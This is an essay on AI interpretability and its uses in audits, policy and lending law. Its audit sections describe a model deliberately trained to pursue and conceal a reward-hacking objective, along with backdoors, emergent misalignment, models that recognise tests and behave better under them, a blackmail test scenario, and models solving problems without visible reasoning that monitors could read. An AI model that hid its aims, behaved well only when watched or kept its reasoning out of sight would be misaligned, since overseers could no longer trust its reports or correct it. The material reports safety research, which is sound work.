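| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, together going from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. The numbers are small, and the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The study also had no comparison group of players who attempted both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's moves in between. The players may have got better at guessing what a computer would play, or the second set may have been easier; Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty.

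The players' comments add some evidence that they learned ideas and not only a style. One concept involved placing one's own pieces better while restricting the opponent's, often on both sides of the board at once. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop to make the opponent drive it away with a pawn, then withdrew it to the square the grandmaster had wanted to use immediately. The pawn's move weakened the opponent's king just enough to make a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" after seeing the calculation. This player had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

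One grandmaster did not fully learn another concept, which involved giving up material to gain space. The grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed some of the finer ideas behind it, then rejected AlphaZero's move in a later puzzle. Schut and colleagues suggest that people prioritize other things, such as getting the king to safety, and that they may need more examples to learn this concept. They also noticed that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose a more familiar one.

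The study is fairly good evidence that human experts can learn some knowledge absent from human play. It doesn't show how much, because the researchers had already discarded every concept that another AI could not learn. The grandmasters also didn't learn how AlphaZero's network detects a concept or combines it with others. A player can learn a chess idea from examples without being able to put it into words, let alone trace it through the weights.

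That matters more in science than in chess. Newsroom America reports that it is hard to judge how completely the grandmasters understood the ideas, and that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists would also be dissatisfied with a method they could use but not fully explain to their colleagues. Been Kim, a researcher on the chess study, accepts that people may learn nothing from complex scientific networks, but considers it urgent to try.

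### A theory of how networks learn

Some researchers hope to avoid the difficulty of reading individual networks by finding general laws of training. In a 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues use five kinds of evidence to argue that a theory of these laws is already emerging, and they propose calling it "learning mechanics".

- Mathematicians can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Networks become simpler to describe in certain limits, such as when their layers become infinitely wide.
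- Simple formulas predict some overall results of training, such as how performance improves with size.
- Researchers can separate the effects of some training settings, such as the size of each step, from the rest of the process.
- Different networks trained on different tasks often show the same behaviour.

The simplest solvable case has two weights, w₁ and w₂, one after the other, with no ReLU in between. The output is w₁w₂x, and training should make it equal to sx, where s is the strength of a pattern in the data. If both weights start small and equal and training takes very small steps, their product u changes according to one equation.

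rate of change of u = 2u(s − u)

When u is tiny, the right-hand side is tiny too, so u barely changes at first. Then it rises quickly and levels off at s. Starting from 0.001, u gets halfway to s after about 3.5 units of training time if s is 1, and after about 6.2 if s is 0.5. The equation predicts a sudden improvement, when it will happen, and that the network will learn a strong pattern before a weak one. Nanda's team could not predict when its network would suddenly get better at modular addition, but that network had ReLU neurons and attention, which this calculation leaves out.

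The formulas for performance are less detailed and apply to much larger models. They typically have the following form, where N is the number of parameters and a, b and c are constants that researchers fit to smaller models.

loss = a / Nᵇ + c

If b is 0.1, making a model ten times as large cuts the loss above the floor c by about 21 percent. Developers use such formulas to decide how large a model to train, but the formulas don't predict which circuits the larger model will contain.

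Simon and colleagues aim for this level of description. They want to predict averages and overall statistics accurately, and do not seek worst-case guarantees. The hardness proofs, by contrast, concern only the worst case. With a theory of the kinds of structure that training normally produces, researchers might learn whether those structures are easier to find than the ones in the proofs. Such a theory could also justify or rule out the assumption that networks store information linearly, on which Sutter's repair depends.

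Despite its confident title, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon et al.) says that understanding "remains primitive", that developers discovered most training methods by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. The paper also points out that steam engines came before thermodynamics and helped to inspire it. This shows that a theory can come after the technology it explains, but not that deep learning will get one.

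They compare their proposed theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect each to help the other. The comparison also suggests that even a successful theory would not replace the study of individual models. Such a theory might predict that networks of a certain kind will learn common patterns first and store them as directions, but a person who wants to know why a particular model refused a loan would still have to find the relevant directions in that model and trace how they affected its decision.

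## Audits for hidden objectives: what partial understanding can detect

A company has to decide whether to release a language model before anyone can fully explain it. With partial evidence, it is easier to show that a model has a particular fault than to certify that it has none. Anthropic tested how much partial understanding can detect, using a model it had deliberately given a fault.

### A model trained to please its grader

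In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers in place of human raters. Reward models can score some answers too highly, and this version of Claude learned to give those answers even when they were worse for users.

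Researchers first trained Claude on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some are harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others are dangerous, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained Claude to act on 47 of the preferences and conceal why. Claude also acted on the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim as well as the 47 specific habits.

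Four teams that knew none of this had three days to work out what was wrong. Three of them could study the weights and search the training data, and all three found the hidden objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, data searches and conversations designed to make Claude reveal it. The fourth team could only talk to Claude through an API and did not find the objective.

The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the contest doesn't show that they succeeded by looking inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) says that earlier successes at this audit relied crucially on the data. The data included the Oxford documents, so anyone who searched it for "reward model" could find them.

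A team led by Trenton Bricken later had AI agents repeat the audit. The agents succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same data as Claude, but failed with one whose training data left out the Oxford documents. The autoencoder may therefore have been little more than a way to search the training data. Such a search is still useful to a company auditing its own model, but outside auditors rarely have the training data, and a fault that arises by accident may have no document describing it.

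### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente's team, also at Anthropic, built a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the model under study. The first, V, receives an activation h and writes a description. The second, R, estimates h from the description alone.

text = V(h)

h′ = R(text)

error = ‖h − h′‖²

Training adjusts both networks to reduce the error. The finished tools recovered 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

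The two networks could achieve a low error with text that is false or even unreadable, by developing a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both networks on summaries written by another Claude model. They then tested for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The error rose only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

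The descriptions still contain many false details. The description for a passage about Korean historical records included a chronicle that was not in the passage. The researchers trust a claim more if it concerns the general theme and recurs at several positions in the text.

They also tested whether the descriptions capture something that affects Claude's answers. Claude Opus 4.6 read in a prompt that even numbers earn a reward, and a user then asked it for an odd number. Claude almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description of one activation, used R to convert both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activation at that position. Claude then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change had less effect.

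The team ran the audit with agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no knowledge of the original study. This time, neither the description tool nor the autoencoder had been trained on the Oxford documents. An agent succeeded if it established that Claude knew its odd habits exploited faults in reward models.

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of adding an autoencoder | Effect of adding the description tool |
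|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable help | Agents could find the aim |
| Early data only, including the Oxford documents | No reliable help | No help, because searching worked well alone |
| All of it | No reliable help | More agents found the aim |

In a typical successful audit without access to the training data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and read descriptions that called the chocolate an example of known biases in reward models. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the general idea.

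Agents did better with only the early data than with all of it. When they had all of it, they assumed the fault came from the later stages of training and mostly searched there.

The first row of the table is good evidence that internal methods can add something conversation and autoencoders had not reliably provided. But V began as a copy of the audited model, so it had indirectly absorbed the Oxford documents, and its descriptions may have drawn on that knowledge as well as on the activation it was given. That possibility matters little for exposing the aim, but it makes the descriptions weaker evidence of what Claude was computing at that moment.

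The choice of layer mattered too. The successful tool read a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier research on the same model had found a feature for reward-model bias. The output of tools trained two-thirds of the way through included individual preferences but no mention of reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have known which layer to choose.

### Neurons as detectors

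If most neurons have few meanings, as recent work on Qwen and Llama suggests, an auditor could also use neurons directly. Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for detecting harmful text, based on the passages that activate each neuron, automatic descriptions and J-lens readings. The chosen neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than trained classifiers.

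However, an auditor who suspects that a model has an unknown aim has no labelled examples to train a classifier on. Examining individual neurons doesn't require labelled examples, but the auditor still has to know which of several hundred thousand to watch.

One way to look for hidden behaviour in a finetuned model, meaning one that has had extra training, is to compare each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Shone and Dunlap did this for models with three kinds of planted behaviour. Some had a backdoor, which makes a model behave differently when its input contains a trigger. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. The rest had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison identified neurons behind the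 planted behaviour and helped an auditor find that behaviour.

Subliminal learning is the most interesting case because a search of the training data would probably find nothing suspicious. However, the method requires the original model, which a company has for its own products but outsiders usually have only for open-weight models.

Shone and Dunlap also studied "unlearning", extra training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They tested public models whose makers had tried to remove knowledge useful for cyberattacks. The models did worse on questions about cyberattacks, but most of the methods appeared to have hidden the knowledge through a mechanism resembling a backdoor instead of removing it. Someone who tested the models only with these questions would have thought them safer than they were.

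### Evidence from inside the model before a release

Companies now include evidence from inside their models in system cards, the testing reports they publish with new models. Much of this evidence concerns evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model with this awareness could pass every test and still behave badly the rest of the time.

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers recorded the model's activations for a prompt stating that it was being tested and for a matched prompt without that statement. The difference between the two sets of activations at each layer gave them a direction for evaluation awareness. They then ran nine alignment tests while subtracting this direction from the residual stream at every layer, in amounts up to a tenth of the average size of the activations in the middle layer.

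Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later checked the transcripts with their description tool. They sampled 50 positions from each response and counted the transcript as showing awareness if the tool described the situation as a test at any of them. Six of the nine tests showed almost no awareness even before the subtraction. In the other three, awareness fell steadily as the researchers subtracted more, both in the descriptions and in what Claude wrote.

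This shows that the subtraction reduced awareness, but not how Claude would behave without that awareness. Anthropic's similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did measure behaviour. Misbehaviour rose from 0 to 8 percent, which showed that the original tests had made the model look better than it was. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review on LessWrong, calls the 8 percent figure "more believable".

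The description tool also detected awareness of being tested that Claude did not express. It flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both of them conversations about designing tests, so the researchers treated a rate of about 5 percent as background noise. The rate was higher in 10 of 16 tests, and in 7 of those 10 Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

More recent system cards quantify this kind of evidence. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connected Claude's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1.

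cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is a good one. If awareness made Claude more careful, the tests understate the danger, but if Claude took more risks because it thought nothing was real, they overstate it. Anthropic's earlier work on Sonnet 4.5 shows that such an effect can be measured.

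Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a broader claim, that severe and pervasive unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". It gives four reasons. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately adversarial training, and the particular training these models had, each make it "somewhat unlikely". No single reason is enough for "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on the four being at least partly independent. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. If so, the current assessment would be weaker evidence, and perhaps the record of earlier models would be too, since those models also had to pass tests.

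In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". It attributes the increase to the models' behaviour in recent cybersecurity tests, not to anything its researchers found in the models' activations.

### What a clean result is worth

A search that finds nothing is evidence of absence if it would probably have found something that was there. How strong that evidence is depends on how often the search misses. So it can be reasonable to treat absence of evidence as evidence of absence, which *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a LessWrong post, accuses the August risk report of doing.

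Suppose a share p of models have a hidden aim, an audit catches a share d of those, and models without one always pass.

chance of a hidden aim after a clean audit = p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The table takes p as 10 percent, an invented figure.

| Share of hidden aims the audit catches | Chance of one after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 25% | 7.7% |
| 75% | 2.7% |
| 99% | 0.11% |

If an audit catches only a quarter of hidden aims, a clean result hardly changes the odds that a model has one. To get the risk down to about one in a thousand, the audit has to catch 99 percent. Anthropic's goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027 would be a large advance, but "most" could still mean a detection rate like the one in the middle row.

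Nobody knows d for real models, because measuring it would require knowing which hidden aims the audits missed. Researchers can measure it for planted aims, but three successes in four attempts on one model are weak evidence of how well audits detect other kinds of fault.

Internal methods can also miss what a model openly writes. In one of the 16 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer. Claude's writing expressed suspicion of a test more often than the descriptions did. The 50 sampled positions often did not include the few sentences where Claude wrote this, and even the descriptions of neighbouring words did not mention a test.

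A positive result can also be wrong. If the audit in the middle row also flagged 5 percent of harmless models, a flagged model would have only a 62.5 percent chance of having a hidden aim. But auditors can investigate a flagged model and may find evidence that doesn't depend on the tool.

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's internal activity showed it persistently representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them, so people can check the cause without trusting the descriptions. An audit that finds nothing gives auditors no similar lead. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial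 understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

### Nanda's argument against relying on interpretability

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, rejects an argument he used to believe. Many people in AI safety have hoped that interpretability could guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, because a model's activations would be harder to fake than its answers. Nanda thinks this argument holds conversation and behavioural tests to a strict standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Current tools leave errors, and researchers who find no sign of deception can't rule out that they overlooked it. He expects no current line of research to achieve high reliability, meaning something like a 99.9 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe, for systems much more intelligent than people.

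One commenter on the post argues that researchers who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run only that part, leaving out whatever might be hiding in the rest. An incomplete explanation could then serve as a safeguard. But another commenter replies that existing explanations capture more like 20 to 50 percent of the small parts they cover. Running only the understood part would also make a model less capable today, since GPT-4 lost much of its ability when an autoencoder's copy replaced its activations at just one point.

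A different comment favours internal methods, because conversation may reveal more in these experiments than it would in a commercial model. Companies work hard to train their products to sound friendly, whereas researchers put much less effort into how their audit models sound.

Nanda would keep using interpretability alongside other imperfect methods, such as reading a model's written reasoning, looking for inconsistencies between copies of a model, and setting traps for the model. If internal tools miss 25 percent of hidden aims, behavioural tests miss 40 percent, and their failures are unrelated, using both would miss 10 percent. He is also less sure that his forecast would hold if large numbers of AI researchers took over the work.

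### When models stop writing down their reasoning

Reading a model's written reasoning is often the easiest of these methods, but it is becoming less dependable. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, tests leading models before their release. Its study *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), based partly on 25 expert interviews, warned in May that the foundations of current oversight were likely to erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI agent were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

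AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. AISI judges that other monitoring methods, including those that read a model's internals, cannot yet fully replace reading its visible reasoning.

Anthropic's interpretability team has changed its priorities, partly for the same reason. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how networks work. It now prioritizes catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of misbehaviour that has already occurred.

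## Legislators and courts: the claim that the black box was solved, and what laws require

Legislators rarely examine neural networks themselves, so they rely on what companies and researchers tell them. In November 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told President Biden that the black box problem no longer existed, and later told a House of Lords inquiry the same. Others have told governments that nobody understands these systems at all. Both claims affect what people expect the law to require when, for example, a computer refuses someone a loan.

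### The claim that the problem was resolved

Just after Biden signed an executive order requiring AI companies to report to the government, Andreessen Horowitz objected in an open letter, which the heads of Replit and Shopify also signed, the Press Herald reported. The firm noted that safety advocates often call AI models black boxes, but said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", without naming them. It added that these advancements ensured the integrity of open-source models, which it wanted to protect from regulation.

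Researchers had made progress by then, but on a much smaller scale. They had explained small networks that do modular addition and part of how GPT-2 small picks a name to complete a sentence. GPT-4 had written descriptions of the neurons in a GPT-2 model, but most scored badly. The newest result, published a month earlier, was Bricken's dictionary of features for a one-layer transformer. Nobody had yet published such a dictionary for a commercial language model.

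The remark about open-source models also confuses secrecy with complexity, because publishing a model's weights does not make them easier to understand. Even fully understanding a model would not ensure its integrity, because an expert who did so might find a backdoor.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the statement "massively against the scientific consensus", according to *Lies and deception*, Lovely's 2024 article attacking the firm's campaign against a California AI safety bill. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, later retracted the claim but left it pinned to the top of his Twitter page. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the letter, admitted he had not checked the text first. He called the statement "clearly incorrect" but added that the issue mattered little to him. Yudkowsky and Soares collect these replies in *Do experts understand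 what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book arguing against building superhuman AI, and say they know of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

Some critics thought interpretability researchers shared the blame. Casper (2024), in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May*, argues that Anthropic oversold its work and that this seems to have led to the claim. Commenters replied that Anthropic had always described the problem as far from solved, and that the error was the firm's. The dates favour the commenters, because the phrases Casper objects to most, such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", come from May 2024, six months after the letter. Anthropic's October 2023 announcement could have contributed, since it described the next main obstacle as engineering rather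 than science, but only if readers missed that the result concerned a one-layer network.

In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee did not adopt the claim when describing the technology. It explained that people typically call these models black boxes because it is "not always possible to trace exactly" how an input leads to an output. The committee listed this difficulty, along with invented answers and bias, among the reasons to doubt that language models should be used in critical infrastructure soon. It thought interpretability was highly likely to improve somewhat within three years. It cited evidence of the difficulties from Google, Microsoft and the Royal Statistical Society, among others. It quoted Andreessen Horowitz on a different subject, the danger that large AI companies would use fears about safety to gain protection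 from competitors.

The claim therefore seems to have had little effect on that report. It matters more that a well-funded firm could present the claim to two governments with the signatures of respected technologists, at least one of whom had not checked it. In January 2025, more than two dozen researchers, including some at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a paper whose title alone contradicts the firm's claim.

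### The claim that nobody understands these systems

AI companies often say the opposite about their own products. Amodei wrote in 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that outsiders are right to be alarmed by this. Leo Gao said something similar in 2024, while working on interpretability at OpenAI. Yudkowsky and Soares report that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have acknowledged this too.

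Yudkowsky and Soares guess that interpretability is between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way to where it needs to be, a hundredfold range with no calculation behind it. But they are right to contrast language models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's engineers could have explained every number in the program, because they would not have put one in without a reason.

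Their best example also shows why "nobody understands" is too strong. In 2024 many language models incorrectly ranked 9.11 above 9.9. Researchers at Transluce tested a Llama model on this comparison and looked up descriptions of the neurons that fired most strongly. Some of these neurons responded to dates, the attacks of 11 September or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 if the numbers are dates or verses. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that the same fault in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

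Nanda dismissed the claim that the problem was solved, but he also rejects the view that neural networks are complete black boxes. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that they are "only kind of a black box", and compared studying them to biology, which explains a great deal about organisms that nobody designed to be understood.

Governments have based very different policies on the same premise. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge of AI, because the reasoning behind an output "may be unknowable". According to Wired-Gov, which carries official announcements, the committee's answer was stronger testing of what models produce. This policy makes sense whether or not anyone ever explains the models, though behavioural tests are less reliable if a model can recognise them.

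In the same month, a group of US senators published a roadmap for AI policy that put more emphasis on explanation. They wrote that "the opaque nature of some AI systems may be unacceptable" where US law requires a clear understanding of how an automated system works. They asked congressional committees to consider requiring transparency and explainability in high-risk uses. The roadmap's recommendations created no legal duty.

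The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats opacity as a research problem. It says that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are poorly understood, and that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the systems hard to predict and therefore hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan calls for an interpretability research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

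Interpretability researchers had asked for something similar. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI*, a submission to the public consultation on the plan, says that human understanding of superhuman AI is "both achievable and essential". Its main argument is that people can always open up an AI, unlike a cleverer human opponent. This is a reply to Geoffrey Hinton's remark that people will be like three-year-olds beside such systems. The argument shows that researchers will have access to the numbers inside an AI, but they have usually had trouble working out what those numbers mean. The researchers also stood to benefit from the funding, though they know the subject better than most who replied.

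Official statements in 2026 were more specific. In December, for example, the AI Security Institute judged that tools for reading a model's internals could not yet fully replace the model's written reasoning. Unlike "nobody understands AI", that statement specifies a task, a tool and a standard, so later work can prove it out of date. The vaguer claim can be used both by journalists and by companies resisting demands for explanations.

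### Dean Ball's objection to expecting an explanation

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked on the White House's Action Plan, thinks the senators asked for something that may not exist. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, he describes neural networks as emergent orders, economist Friedrich Hayek's term for systems, such as markets, that arise from human action without human design. Such systems keep whatever works, so they need not work in a way people can follow.

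Ball supports this with Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if no calculation shorter than running it can predict its result. Wolfram thinks that trained networks succeed partly by using such processes, and that requiring networks to be understandable would take this power away. Ball also quotes Chris Olah's worry that very rare features may be the "dark matter" of a network, numerous but beyond the reach of researchers' tools. Ball praises the work on sparse autoencoders, which had gone better than he expected, but concludes that "regulations that expect perfect explainability from neural networks are unlikely to age well".

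He is probably right about perfect explainability, which no one has achieved even for the small networks that do modular addition. But the senators did not ask for it. They wrote about cases where the law already requires a clear understanding, and most such laws require much less than a complete account of a network.

Irreducibility also matters less here than it first appears. It stops people from predicting an output without running the model, but a lender can run its model as often as it likes. To find out whether a smaller debt would have changed a decision, the lender can lower the debt and run the model again. Ball himself expects engineers to make models fairly predictable. When a human loan officer makes the decision, no one asks how the officer's neurons produced it, but the officer's employer still has to give the applicant a reason.

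Ball's argument is strongest against a law that would require a full explanation of a network before it can be used. Amodei is far more optimistic about interpretability, but he also opposes, for now, requiring companies to use it to examine their networks. He thinks the methods are so undeveloped that it isn't clear what a law should require.

### The European right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions made by a computer alone that seriously affect a person. Where such decisions are allowed, the person can usually demand a human review. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

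The EU Court of Justice ruled on this question in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found her not creditworthy enough. She wanted to know how it had reached that result, and Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets as part of its reason for withholding information.

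The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A company cannot meet this duty with a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would help her understand the decision. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

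If a company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two sides' interests. National law cannot automatically exclude access because a trade secret is involved.

The ruling deals mainly with secrecy and the reader's lack of technical skill, the two simpler kinds of opacity that Burrell distinguished from complexity. Its procedure for trade secrets addresses the first, and its ban on answering with a formula addresses the second. Complexity still matters because the ruling requires companies to explain the principles "actually applied". A company whose experts cannot tell which principles its network applies may give a clear and concise explanation that is false.

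The Court had already extended these rights to many loan decisions in the SCHUFA case of December 2023. It held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A lender therefore cannot always avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve decisions that are based heavily on the score.

### The AI Act and its new dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under Article 13, the company that makes such a system must design it to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The system must also come with instructions that cover its accuracy, its limitations, the measures for human oversight and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output.

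Article 86 applies when an organisation uses a high-risk system's output to make a decision that seriously affects someone. That person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can cover a decision that a person made with a computer's help.

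The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Less than a week before, an amending regulation postponing them came into force, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, including credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products, such as toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

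The law firm Cuatrecasas says in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the amendment clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market. These systems are generally exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly, so some lenders' existing models may stay outside Article 13 well after 2027. The Act already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament Research timeline updated in October 2026.

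Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from the high-risk requirements, but it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems. Loan applicants therefore probably won't be able to use it before December 2027 either. Until then, applicants in the EU who are refused a loan have to rely mainly on the GDPR.

The delay gives researchers 16 more months, but legislators did not grant it to let interpretability research advance. Supporters described the amendment as simplifying the rules and reducing burdens. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains that the changes are mostly cosmetic and the EU has only gained time. If she is right that little changed, lenders will face much the same demands in 2027 as they would have faced in 2026.

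### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

US law is older and more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days. If it refuses, it must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The reasons must be specific and accurately describe factors the lender considered. Saying only that the applicant did not meet a qualifying score or internal standards is not enough.

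According to the official commentary on Regulation B, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against them. "Too many recent credit applications" can therefore be a sufficient reason, even if the lender doesn't explain why the model counts them against the applicant.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, then responsible for most of these rules, told lenders that the rules apply however complex an algorithm is. A lender that cannot give accurate reasons cannot use its failure to understand its own model as a defence. The bureau's circular was only guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B.

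Amodei writes that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" in mortgage assessment because the law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Opacity does rule out a model if nobody can give accurate reasons for its decisions. But the law does not require lenders to know the circuit behind a decision, and for many models they can find the reasons without it.

### One refused loan

Suppose Ana applies for a loan, and the lender's neural network scores her from four facts: her income, her monthly debt payments, her missed payments and the age of her oldest account. The network has thousands of weights that nobody has interpreted. Ana scores 52, and the lender requires 60. The lender changes one or two facts at a time and reruns the network. All numbers here are invented.

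| Change to Ana's application | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | Refused |
| Debt payments of €400 a month instead of €700 | 61 | Approved |
| No missed payment instead of one | 58 | Refused |
| Oldest account 5 years old instead of 1 | 54 | Refused |
| No missed payment and a 5-year-old account | 66 | Approved |

The lender can now tell Ana that either smaller debt payments or an older account with no missed payment would have been enough. The lender obtained this information without examining the network's internals, and it is the kind of information that the Court of Justice suggested might satisfy the GDPR.

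The reruns also test the actual network. An outsider who builds a simple imitation instead may identify a factor that the original never uses, as Rudin thinks happened with COMPAS. However, reruns can mislead if they use applicants who could not exist. For example, if Ana's income is doubled but the tax she pays stays the same, the network may respond strangely to a combination absent from its training data.

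Choosing the main reason to give Ana in a US notice is harder. Removing the missed payment raises her score by 6 points if her account is 1 year old, but by 12 if it is 5 years old. If the lender changes each fact on its own, her debt is the main reason, with an effect of 9 points. If the lender first makes the account older, the missed payment becomes the main reason, with an effect of 12 points. A common compromise, the Shapley value, averages each fact's effect over every order in which the lender could make the changes.

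missed payment = (6 + 12) / 2 = 9

age of account = (2 + 8) / 2 = 5

If the effect of Ana's debt does not depend on the other facts, her debt and her missed payment now tie at 9 points each.

A traditional scorecard would not have this ambiguity, because it gives each fact a fixed number of points. The commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing an applicant's points for each factor with the average for other applicants, such as those who only just passed. A network that combines facts does not assign each one a fixed number of points, so this comparison isn't possible. Knowing the circuit would not remove the ambiguity, because the disagreement is about what "main reason" means when two facts act together. The lender could avoid it by reporting both facts.

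Most of the duties in Ana's case require no knowledge of the circuit.

| Duty | What the lender or maker can use | Is the circuit needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell Ana what part the software played and which data it used (EU) | Records of the process | No |
| Explain the principles applied to her data (EU) | A description of the factors, and reruns | No, with only a few factors |
| Give specific and accurate reasons (US) | The factors' effects on her score | No, but the lender must choose how to measure them |
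| Let staff interpret the score (EU) | Instructions, error rates and known weaknesses | Usually not |
| Avoid discriminating by sex or religion (both) | Comparisons between similar applicants | Not to find a difference, but perhaps to find its cause |

The answers change if the lender instead gives a language model a year of Ana's bank statements and asks whether to lend. The model would then have perhaps 1,000 transactions described in words, rather than four facts. The lender could ask the model for its reasons, but the answer might be false. For example, Claude described adding numbers by the method taught in school, but the features that Lindsey's team traced showed a different method. If the lender copied such an answer into its notice, it could give Ana a reason that was clear and specific but wrong.

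The lender could still rerun the model with transactions removed, but this can miss transactions that matter. If either of two payments to gambling sites is enough to cause a refusal, removing only one changes nothing, so both look harmless until the lender removes them together. Testing every pair of 1,000 transactions takes 499,500 runs, and testing every group of three takes about 166 million. In practice the lender would remove whole categories, such as all gambling, which works only if someone thinks of the right category.

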